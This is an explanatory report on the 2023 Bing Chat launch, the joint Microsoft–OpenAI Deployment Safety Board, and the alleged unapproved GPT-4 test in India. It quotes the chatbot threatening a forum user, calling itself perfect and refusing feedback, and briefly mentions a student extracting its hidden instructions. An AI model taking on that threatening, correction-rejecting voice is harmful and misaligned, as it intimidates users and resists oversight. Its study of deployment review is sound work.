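# The 2023 Bing Chat launch and the joint Microsoft–OpenAI deployment safety review

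## The partnership, the model and the search chatbot

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) that OpenAI had built but not yet released under its own name. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them and called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. According to later press reports and court testimony, Microsoft had tried a GPT-4-based version on the public in India in late 2022, before the two companies' shared review body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), had approved it.

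OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, that November. OpenAI made the model in all four cases, but in the India and Bing cases Microsoft ran the product people used. Who could have stopped a release therefore depends on what the two companies had agreed and which parts of the chatbot each built.

### What the companies had agreed by 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control, so its board of directors governed the whole business and could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned a few days later.

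Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent its computing from Azure, Microsoft's network of data centres. Building a product would have required OpenAI to change its focus, so it intended to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling it. The licensing would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for a system that could master any field to the level of a world expert.

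Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse a licence that went against its mission. That option lets OpenAI veto a licence, but it gives the company no obvious control over a product that Microsoft later builds with a model it already has.

The fullest public account of the contracts is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ended an inquiry into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. There were three rounds of agreements, in July 2019, March 2021 and January 2023. The 2021 round was therefore in force when GPT-4 finished training and when Microsoft first worked with it. Most of the CMA's description concerns the 2023 terms, but its footnotes record two differences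 that matter for 2022:

- Under the 2019 agreements Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising what came out of the partnership. From 2021 OpenAI could sell too, within limits that the CMA blacked out at the companies' request.
- Under both the 2019 and the 2021 agreements Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to the OpenAI nonprofit. It never used the right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. During the India test, then, Microsoft could have had a seat among the directors and had chosen not to take one.

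The size of the 2021 investment is also blacked out. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from documents seen by Fortune that Microsoft had earlier invested $2 billion, which neither company had announced. The figure fits the CMA's total of $13 billion, of which $1 billion came in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023. The same documents show that OpenAI needed the money, since it projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 against more than $416 million in spending on computing and data alone.

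OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, and Microsoft supplied the machines. The CMA describes Microsoft as having an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which excluded AGI and left OpenAI with identical rights. Those are the 2023 terms, and they may not all have applied a year earlier. But Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to an older model, GPT-3, since September 2020. Kahn lists several Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI models by January 2023, including an image generator in Bing and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft also sold its Azure customers access to the models. OpenAI sold access through its own interface, and from 30 November 2022 it ran ChatGPT, its free public chatbot.

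The published contract terms do not settle whether OpenAI could forbid a particular Microsoft release. Two sentences in the CMA decision that bear directly on this are partly redacted. The first concerns something that neither company may do with OpenAI's models, and the second concerns any use of OpenAI's intellectual property. The redacted text may or may not include a duty to pass a safety review. The published text does not mention the DSB.

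The public record contains much more evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI than of OpenAI's influence over Microsoft's products. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, meaning that it could sway the company's commercial policy but not determine it. Microsoft conceded this. OpenAI at first denied it, then later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. Some of that leverage came from computing, since OpenAI could not train or sell models without Azure. However, many of the internal documents the CMA cites date from 2023 and 2024, so they are only a loose guide to 2022. In the United States, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, covered this partnership and two others. Staff found that at least one of the three gave the cloud company advance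 notice of important decisions by the AI developer, but did not identify which.

### How a search chatbot is assembled

The first step is to train a model to predict text. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one token is about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

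P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this product rises for the text in the collection. To produce new text, the software picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 112 million novels, according to FTC staff. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's hardware and did not give a comparable figure when it announced the model.

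A model in this state continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The second step, fine-tuning, addresses this by training the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that estimates which reply a person would prefer, then adjust the first model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way. According to Kahn, a team there began the work in early 2022 because GPT-3 often failed to give users what they wanted and conversations offered constant feedback.

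It is harder to say who fine-tuned the model for Bing. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI had shared its "next generation GPT model" in the summer of 2022, and that it was much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The post does not specify how much fine-tuning the model had received by then, or which company fine-tuned the version that Bing eventually ran. This matters because fine-tuning strongly affects a chatbot's manner.

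Everything after that point was Microsoft's work. Ribas called the result Prometheus and described it as an AI model, but the system he went on to describe had several parts: OpenAI's model, Bing's index of the web, and a component called the Bing Orchestrator that passed material between them. The companies did not call the model GPT-4 at the launch, and the name became public only in March. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*, an Associated Press report on the event, wrote of "ChatGPT-like technology".

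Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's description of its safety measures, gives the example of a user planning an anniversary trip who asks for places within a three-hour flight of London Heathrow. The Orchestrator turns the request into search queries, and may run several rounds of them. Microsoft's software then assembles the model's input from the user's message, the recent conversation history, the top search results, and a set of hidden instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt and most of the industry calls a system prompt. The model generates a reply from this input, and the software adds links to the source pages. In the example, the reply names Bilbao, Copenhagen and Reykjavik, with numbered references.

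The metaprompt is ordinary text, such as Microsoft's sample instruction to "communicate in the user's language of choice". An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it the quickest way to change how a chatbot behaves. Its control is weak, however, because the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the web pages and the user's words, and all of them affect the probabilities of what comes next. Nothing in the basic mechanism gives the operator's instructions priority, and how far the model favours them depends mostly on its fine-tuning. A language model also has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives, so as a chat grows longer, earlier exchanges make up more of the input and the metaprompt makes up less.

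Supplying the model with search results is called grounding. It lets the chatbot discuss events that happened after GPT-4's training data ended, and it gives users sources to check replies against. Grounding makes an answer more likely to be faithful to the sources but does not guarantee it. Microsoft warned that the chatbot might still include claims that appeared in none of its sources, and the company's early evaluations suggested that this was more common with calculations, financial figures, and exact dates and prices.

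The last layer consists of classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft ran them on users' messages and the model's replies. When a classifier flagged something, the software could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Filters like these check finished text and do not change the model, so a strange or hostile reply can pass through if it doesn't fit a listed category.

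Microsoft says its first exploratory work on GPT-4 took place in late summer 2022, when its staff and OpenAI's red teamed the model together, deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, with no extra safeguards in place. Microsoft's own teams later red teamed the Bing product.

This division of labour gave the two companies different means of stopping a release. Microsoft controlled the metaprompt, the retrieval, the filters and the list of people who could log in, so it could change or withdraw Bing Chat within hours without anyone's agreement. OpenAI's influence came earlier, when it trained the model and decided whether to hand it over. Once Microsoft had a working copy, OpenAI had no direct control over the product, at least none that either company has described. It would have had to rely on the contract, its bargaining position over future models, or the DSB.

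### Timeline, August 2022 to November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training at OpenAI |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft begins exploratory tests of GPT-4 |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests a GPT-4-based chatbot on the public in India, according to later press reports and testimony |
| 23 November 2022 | A user complains on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" is misbehaving |
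| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, worth $10 billion |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing, with its chatbot, as a limited preview |
| 8 February 2023 | A Stanford student, Kevin Liu, gets the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions |
| 16 February 2023 | The New York Times publishes columnist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot |
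| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits chats to five turns per session (one turn is a user's message and the reply) |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |
| 4 May 2023 | Microsoft drops the waiting list for Bing Chat |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| 15 November 2023 | Microsoft renames Bing Chat as Copilot |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board of directors dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive |
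| 21 November 2023 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return |

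## The joint Deployment Safety Board and what it was meant to review

In October 2023, eight months after the Bing launch, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a description of the DSB. They were responding to a request from the UK government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety and had asked leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta also responded (*Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The government's list of good practices was not binding, so each company decided how much to disclose. Microsoft asked readers to take its response together with OpenAI's. The two responses describe the DSB in different words, and the differences affect how the rule applies to the four releases.

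### The published mandate

Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had "together defined capability thresholds", levels of ability that trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". A downstream deployment is a company's use of a model trained by another company in a product, such as Microsoft's use of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing Chat. The review included "model capability discovery", which means finding out what a model can do. Developers do not choose each of a language model's abilities, and they learn about many of them only by testing the finished model.

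Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021. It explained that the companies had expected to need a thorough check on safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) well before any law required one. The companies' second round of contracts also dates from 2021, so the DSB may have been part of that agreement, but the contract terms the CMA published do not show whether it was.

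OpenAI (2023), in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The DSB did not review earlier choices, such as whether to train a model of a given size, so it could in principle have kept GPT-4 from the public but had no say in whether OpenAI built it. OpenAI also compared the DSB to a responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company publicly commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Both focused on the most capable systems, made heavy use of adversarial testing and explicitly addressed alignment.

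Microsoft wrote that the DSB reviewed models, while OpenAI wrote that it approved decisions. OpenAI's version is stronger, because a company that only has to complete a review can still launch after bad findings without breaking the rule. It also matches later press reports and testimony, which describe the DSB's consent as a requirement for release.

OpenAI's phrase "either party" also shows that the DSB's remit covered Microsoft's products. This mattered because, according to the same document, Microsoft was the only outside organisation to which OpenAI distributed the weights of its most powerful models. A company with the weights can run a model without sending requests through the developer's systems.

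The DSB seems to have had little practice before GPT-4. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", which implies that no earlier model had crossed the threshold, including the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant the Bing launch in February 2023 or its own release in March. Microsoft wrote that the DSB had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4", which is consistent with OpenAI's account if the DSB reviewed the others later in 2023. The image generator DALL-E 3 may have been one of them, since Microsoft called it a new frontier model in the blog post announcing its statement, but neither company listed the models.

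These descriptions date from October 2023, but the test in India took place in late 2022. Microsoft wrote that the companies were still refining the process and expected it to change. Microsoft dated the processes to 2021 but gave no date for the thresholds, so the rule in force in 2022 may have been worded differently. Judging the earlier releases by the 2023 text assumes that its substance was already in place.

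### One review per model or one per launch

Microsoft's phrase "first release or downstream deployment" supports two readings. On the narrow reading, the DSB reviews a model once, at whichever event comes first, and both companies may then build with it. On the broad reading, the first release and each downstream deployment each require a review. OpenAI's wording fits the broad reading better, because the DSB approves "decisions" to deploy and a company makes a new decision with each launch.

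The choice of reading changes what the rule required in each of the four cases:

| Release | One review per model | One review per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| India test, late 2022 | Review required, if a test counts as deployment | Review required, if a test counts as deployment |
| Bing launch, February 2023 | Review required only if the DSB had not already reviewed GPT-4 | Review required |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-4, March 2023 | Review required only if the DSB had not already reviewed GPT-4 | Review required |
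| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Depends on whether it counts as a new model | Review required, if it is above the threshold |

GPT-4 Turbo is the hardest model to classify, because developers often update a model without retraining it from scratch, and neither company explained how much a model could change before it needed a new review. Reviewing every update would have sent the DSB a constant stream of small cases, but exempting all updates would have let a company make large changes to an approved model without asking again.

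### What the reviewers had to go on

Before a review, teams prepared what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts", which recorded how the companies had mapped, measured and managed a model's risks. Those three terms come from a risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. The teams also drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models.

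Microsoft illustrated the three steps with Bing Chat. Mapping means finding out how a system can fail, mostly through red teaming. Some Bing red teamers attacked the system, while others used it as an ordinary person would and looked for problems. Measuring means testing at scale and counting the failures. One of Microsoft's metrics, groundedness, measures whether the source material supports each claim in a reply. An unsupported claim scores lower even if it is true. Managing means adding a safeguard, such as a filter or a new instruction in the metaprompt, and then measuring again.

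The artefacts could include evaluations by outsiders, but only "as appropriate". Microsoft did not describe the DSB running its own tests, so the board's members probably judged a model from documents written by the two companies' teams. This arrangement is common in corporate review, but it means that the people who want to launch a product may also be describing its risks. Microsoft partly addressed this with its AI Red Team, which it set up in 2018 and described as independent of the groups that build models and products. By October 2023 it was still putting in place processes to send every high-risk generative product to that team. It is unclear from Microsoft's account whether the team's findings reached the DSB.

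Documents of this kind also have a statistical limit. Microsoft noted that the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, which is why its red teams make repeated attempts. Suppose that a chatbot turns hostile in one conversation out of every thousand, and that testers hold 200 conversations with it. The chance that they see no hostile conversation at all is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about four times in five the artefacts would contain no trace of the problem. Red teamers do better than this because they push a system towards failure, but only in the directions they think of trying.

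### Members and votes

In their descriptions of the DSB, neither company said who its members were, how many there were, how the seats were divided, how it voted, whether it kept minutes or who settled disagreements. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post by an outside observer, gathered the public references to the DSB (the two October statements and an interview The Verge published with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer) and called the details "opaque".

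The voting rule would determine whether OpenAI could have used the DSB to stop a Microsoft product. On a hypothetical board of six, with three members from each company, a four-vote requirement would let either company block a release if its three members voted together. If approval took only three votes, Microsoft could clear its own product without any OpenAI votes. If it took all six, any one member could hold up a launch. If deadlocks went to the two chief executives, they would have to negotiate, and Microsoft would do so as OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing.

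Microsoft's phrase "joint DSB review" and OpenAI's phrase "either party" suggest that both companies had a real say, since it would be odd to set up a joint body whose approval one side could give alone. But this is an inference from two short descriptions, which the companies wrote to show a government that they took safety seriously.

The public record also doesn't show how the DSB reported its decisions. OpenAI's directors seem to have heard about some of them from Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

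### Bodies that are easy to confuse with the DSB

Press accounts use several names for the DSB. The summary of Hagey's reporting calls it a "joint safety committee". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati about an "internal safety board" that reviewed new models. That phrase could refer to either the DSB or a body inside OpenAI. Both companies have other groups with overlapping duties, including two that OpenAI created after the Bing launch.

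| Body | Company | Dates from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Both | Processes set up in 2021 | Approves deployment of models above a capability threshold |
| Board of directors | OpenAI | 2015 | Governs the company and can dismiss the chief executive |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | December 2023 | Assesses risks and advises OpenAI's leadership |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | May 2024 | Can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved |
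| Responsible AI Council | Microsoft | In place by October 2023 | Brings senior executives together on difficult questions |
| Product safety review | Microsoft | In place by October 2023 | Checks a model as built into a product, before release |

The DSB is most easily confused with OpenAI's board of directors, because both are boards. The directors could in principle have ordered OpenAI not to release a model, but they had no authority over Microsoft, and the October 2023 descriptions include no role for them in the DSB's decisions.

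OpenAI (2023) set up the Safety Advisory Group in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December. Under the framework's main rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and would deploy only models that scored medium or below. The chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and keep the directors informed. The directors could reverse safety decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In May 2024 the company announced the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay a release, according to OpenAI (2025).

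The framework was more open than the DSB's rule had been, because anyone could see the score at which OpenAI promised to hold a model back. OpenAI had said in October that lessons from the DSB's review of GPT-4 would shape the framework, but it did not list them. The framework also covered decisions only within OpenAI, whereas the DSB's approval covered Microsoft's deployments too.

Microsoft's product review came after the DSB's. Microsoft described it as a "subsequent" process that it managed independently, in which staff examined the model inside the product, where they could add further safeguards and measure their effect. The order makes sense, since a review of the model alone would miss the effects of the metaprompt and the search results. But it also means the DSB could miss a problem created by the product, leaving only Microsoft's own reviewers to catch it.

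Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its executive vice president for AI, Kevin Scott, chaired the Responsible AI Council, which stood above the product teams. Scott therefore helped settle hard safety questions and was also responsible for the company's AI work.

### A limited test under the published rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it. A partner that holds a copy builds it into a search app with ten million users in one country and shows the new chatbot to 1% of them, or 100,000 people, for four weeks. The partner makes no announcement, collects complaints and can switch the chatbot off at any time. Assume the October 2023 wording applies.

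The rule covers only models above a capability threshold that neither company published, so outsiders cannot check whether a given model is covered. A model's capability decides whether the DSB reviews it, but discovering that capability is part of the review. The companies presumably relied on a rough early measure, such as scores on standard tests. Training compute would be a poor guide, since OpenAI itself wrote that capability can jump without a significant increase in scale. OpenAI called GPT-4 eligible, but it is less clear whether a version fine-tuned by the partner would be, because neither company explained whether an altered copy counts as the same model.

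If the model is above the threshold, the partner cannot argue that the rule applies only to the developer, because the rule explicitly includes downstream deployment and covers decisions by "either party". It also cannot argue that nothing needs approval until the developer releases the model, because a downstream deployment triggers a review on its own.

The partner's best argument is that a small test is not a deployment. Software companies routinely show unfinished features to a small share of their users, and many regard this as part of development. Neither company defined "deployment" or set a minimum number of users, and neither mentioned tests. But Microsoft's own wording weakens the argument. It called the February launch of Bing Chat, which had a waiting list, a "limited release preview", and it listed an "incremental release strategy" among its safeguards. If a preview for selected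 users is a release, it is hard to see why a test on 100,000 people in one country is not. The partner could reply that the Bing preview was a public launch with a press event, while its own test is an experiment it may abandon.

The rule's purpose gives reasons both for and against banning small public tests before approval. A public test can find rare failures that red teaming misses. If the chatbot turns hostile once in a thousand conversations and each of the 100,000 people holds one conversation, the test will produce about 100 examples. A ban deprives reviewers of evidence they need. But those 100 people encounter the failure before anyone has reviewed the model, and they may not know that they are taking part in a test. Limiting the number of users also does not reduce every risk, since one determined user is enough if a model can give useful help with a weapon. A sensible rule might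 let small tests go ahead after a shorter review. The companies may have had such an exemption, but they did not publish one.

The wording is clearest about timing. Microsoft wrote that the review takes place "in advance", so if the test counts as a deployment, approval in the second week is too late. The partner's own product review cannot substitute for the DSB's, because Microsoft described it as a separate, later step.

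The published rule does not cover what happens once a test has started without approval. Neither company named anyone responsible for detecting such a test. Because the partner runs the model itself, the developer might not find out unless the partner reports the test or users complain in public. Neither company described a duty to stop the test, tell the developer's directors, or submit the model for late review.

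## The 2022 test in India

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot with Bing users in India for well over a year before OpenAI gave the company GPT-4. Microsoft called that chatbot Sydney and reused the name for the one it launched in February 2023, so press accounts often treat the two as a single experiment. The dispute over the DSB concerns a narrower claim, made by former OpenAI employees and several news organisations, that Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into the Indian test in 2022 before the DSB had approved it.

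### Sydney before GPT-4

In February 2023, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, gave The Verge the company's main statement on the Indian tests. She called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" and said testing in India began in late 2020, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). She said that what Microsoft learned there had informed the new Bing, and that the company was working on more advanced models.

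Users in the test saw a chat window inside Bing with a blue orb like the one Microsoft used for Cortana, its voice assistant. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years*, found the experience very similar to the product launched in February 2023.

Accounts of the start date differ. MobileSyrup, drawing on the same Verge article, dated the first public tests, in a few countries, to 2021. A press report on Ribas's blog post, *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, said testing in India began in late 2021. Microsoft told the website Futurism only that testing had begun "more than a year ago", according to Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*. These dates are compatible if Microsoft started small in India in late 2020 and expanded during 2021,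 but the company has not published a schedule.

Roulston did not identify the "earlier models". GPT-4 cannot have been among them at the start, because OpenAI did not finish training it until August 2022. Microsoft already had its licence to GPT-3 and also built its own language models, so the first Sydney could have run on either.

GPT-4 could not have reached Indian users before the summer of 2022, when OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company had seen OpenAI's technology "early last summer". If he is right about the timing, Microsoft saw the model before OpenAI had finished training it, and the version it later used in India may have been different.

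### The November 2022 complaint

On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Gupta said it had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that this was useless and that no one would listen, and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." After Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta delusional or paranoid. Mollman (2023) reported these replies in the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*.

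Elsewhere in the thread, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the chatbot became fixated on an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia", according to the software developer Simon Willison. It also told Gupta that it neither wanted feedback nor learned from it, because it was "perfect and superior".

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when he asked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, at first suspected a hoax but then decided it was not one. The date of the post supports his conclusion, because ChatGPT had not yet launched and newspapers would not describe Sydney's habits for nearly three months. A hoaxer would have needed to know the code name and guess how the chatbot would later behave.

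Gupta's behaviour may have made the replies worse. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Gupta grew more aggressive during the exchange, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. A language model continues the text it receives, so an angry conversation makes an angry reply more likely. This is a reason to test a chatbot on angry users, since any search engine will have many of them.

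Other people at Microsoft had a chance to notice the problem when a second user wrote in the thread that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative answered that she wasn't sure she understood and asked whether this was a Bing issue, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), published by the news site Semafor. Her reply suggests that the test's managers had not briefed the staff who dealt with the public, or at least not her.

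The thread attracted no wider attention until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted about it on Mastodon. Schmidt thought Microsoft had used the chatbot in Indonesia as well as India. A day earlier, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had written on Twitter that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". Matsakis reported that Parakhin later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

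Even if nobody had complained, the silence would have been weak evidence that the chatbot behaved well. Suppose that a test produces 100 hostile conversations, and that one in every hundred people who meet the hostile version bothers to write on a forum. The chance that none of them writes is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of such tests would end without a single complaint. On the same made-up figures, each complaint that did arrive would stand for about 100 hostile conversations. Microsoft was running the chatbot and could have searched its own records for threats and insults, if it kept them. Parakhin's remark implies that his team did some analysis, but he did not describe how it worked.

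The missed complaint also weakens Microsoft's argument for public testing. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told the Times columnist Kevin Roose that conversations like his with Sydney "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted Mehdi in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* and argued that companies should instead keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

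A public test in India had already turned up the same kind of behaviour, but Microsoft apparently did not learn of it before launching the product in February. Scott and Mehdi may well be right that laboratory tests miss things, but a public test improves safety only if someone reads the results, and its participants bear the risk either way.

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had either not known about the problem or been negligent in launching anyway. Parakhin's admission fits the first explanation better. But Microsoft told Matsakis that what it had learned, including from these tests, had helped shape its approach to responsible AI. That is hard to believe fully, because the executive in charge did not know what some of the testers had reported.

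### The claim that GPT-4 ran without approval

Coverage in February 2023 was mostly about how the chatbot behaved towards users. Whether the test had been approved became a prominent question in June 2024, when eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers and a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to The New York Times.

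He complained that, as "some employees believed", Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its search engine before anyone had tested it adequately. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that this was his only specific allegation in the Times article. It suggested that the group's charges were so thin because the employees' agreements with OpenAI forbade them from saying more.

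The word "believed" limits the claim. Microsoft ran its own copy of the model, so OpenAI staff would have had to learn from Microsoft what Bing was using in India, or infer it from how the chatbot wrote. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4.

In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to two summaries of the extract, Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey stated as fact that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Hagey also reported that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the test, which is why it became part of the story of his dismissal.

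The New Yorker published the longest investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, on 7 April 2026. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic. A summary in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, includes one claim that goes beyond the Journal's, that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

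If OpenAI gave this advice beforehand, someone there knew about the plan, and Microsoft knew that its partner objected. But Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the deployment at the time. Both statements can be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if OpenAI gave it in general terms before Microsoft had settled on India. The summary gives no name or date for the advice, so this claim should carry less weight than the one about missing approval, which several accounts share.

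Farrow and Marantz also quoted Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who said that it had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam took him to mean the incident, in which case OpenAI failed to respond to a breach. He could also have meant the requirement for approval, in which case Microsoft disregarded the rule.

Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam reported that the confirmation came after the New Yorker article, but it may have come earlier.

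Rosie Campbell repeated the allegation under oath on 7 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in Oakland, California. Campbell had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, later on its AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. She gave this as an example of OpenAI's shift from research towards products.

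Musk's lawyers called Campbell to support their case that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. The India test is an awkward example for that case because Microsoft carried it out. It counts against OpenAI only if OpenAI agreed to the test, or learned of it and did nothing. Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Campbell left OpenAI after it told her it would dissolve her team, so she had reason to be critical. None of this makes her testimony false, and she gave it under penalty of perjury.

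These accounts are not fully independent. The Journal and The New Yorker both reported that a director learned about the test from an employee after a board meeting, so they probably shared some sources. Kokotajlo and Campbell both worked at OpenAI and may have heard the story from the same colleagues. OpenAI staff were well placed to know whether the DSB had approved the model, but less well placed to know what Microsoft was running. The best evidence on that point is Microsoft's own confirmation, because it contradicted the company's earlier denial and did not benefit it.

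It is reasonable to accept that an early GPT-4 reached members of the public in India in 2022 and that the DSB had not approved this beforehand. Microsoft reportedly confirmed the first point. The second rests on Campbell's testimony and on reporting by the Journal and The New Yorker. Whether the lack of prior approval broke the rule depends on whether a test of this kind counted as a deployment, which the companies never defined in public.

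### What the public record leaves open

Many retellings combine the forum complaint with the DSB allegation, so that Gupta becomes a person whom an unapproved GPT-4 insulted. That may be correct, but nobody has demonstrated it. At least three arrangements fit the evidence:

| What was running on 23 November 2022 | Points in favour | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answered Gupta | Microsoft had the model by the summer; the replies closely resemble those of February 2023 | An older model could have sounded similar if Microsoft had tuned it on similar examples |
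| Only an older model was in use | Roulston tied the Sydney name to "earlier models" | The GPT-4 test would then have to fall in the last five weeks of 2022, or have ended before the complaint |
| Both models were in use, for different users or different replies | Software companies often compare versions this way | Nothing in the thread identifies which model answered Gupta |

Roulston's statement is the main evidence for an older model, but she was describing what the name Sydney had originally meant and when the tests began, and her wording does not exclude a change of model in 2022. A few weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version" of the model, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). That period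 includes the February launch but not the tests in India, so the statement does not show which model those tests used.

The resemblance between the two sets of replies is better evidence, since both contain insults, grandiosity and refusals to accept correction. But a chatbot's manner depends heavily on its fine-tuning and its metaprompt, and Microsoft could have carried both over to a new model. Some people have suggested that the later persona came partly from chats with Indian users, which would be another reason for an older Sydney to sound like the new one.

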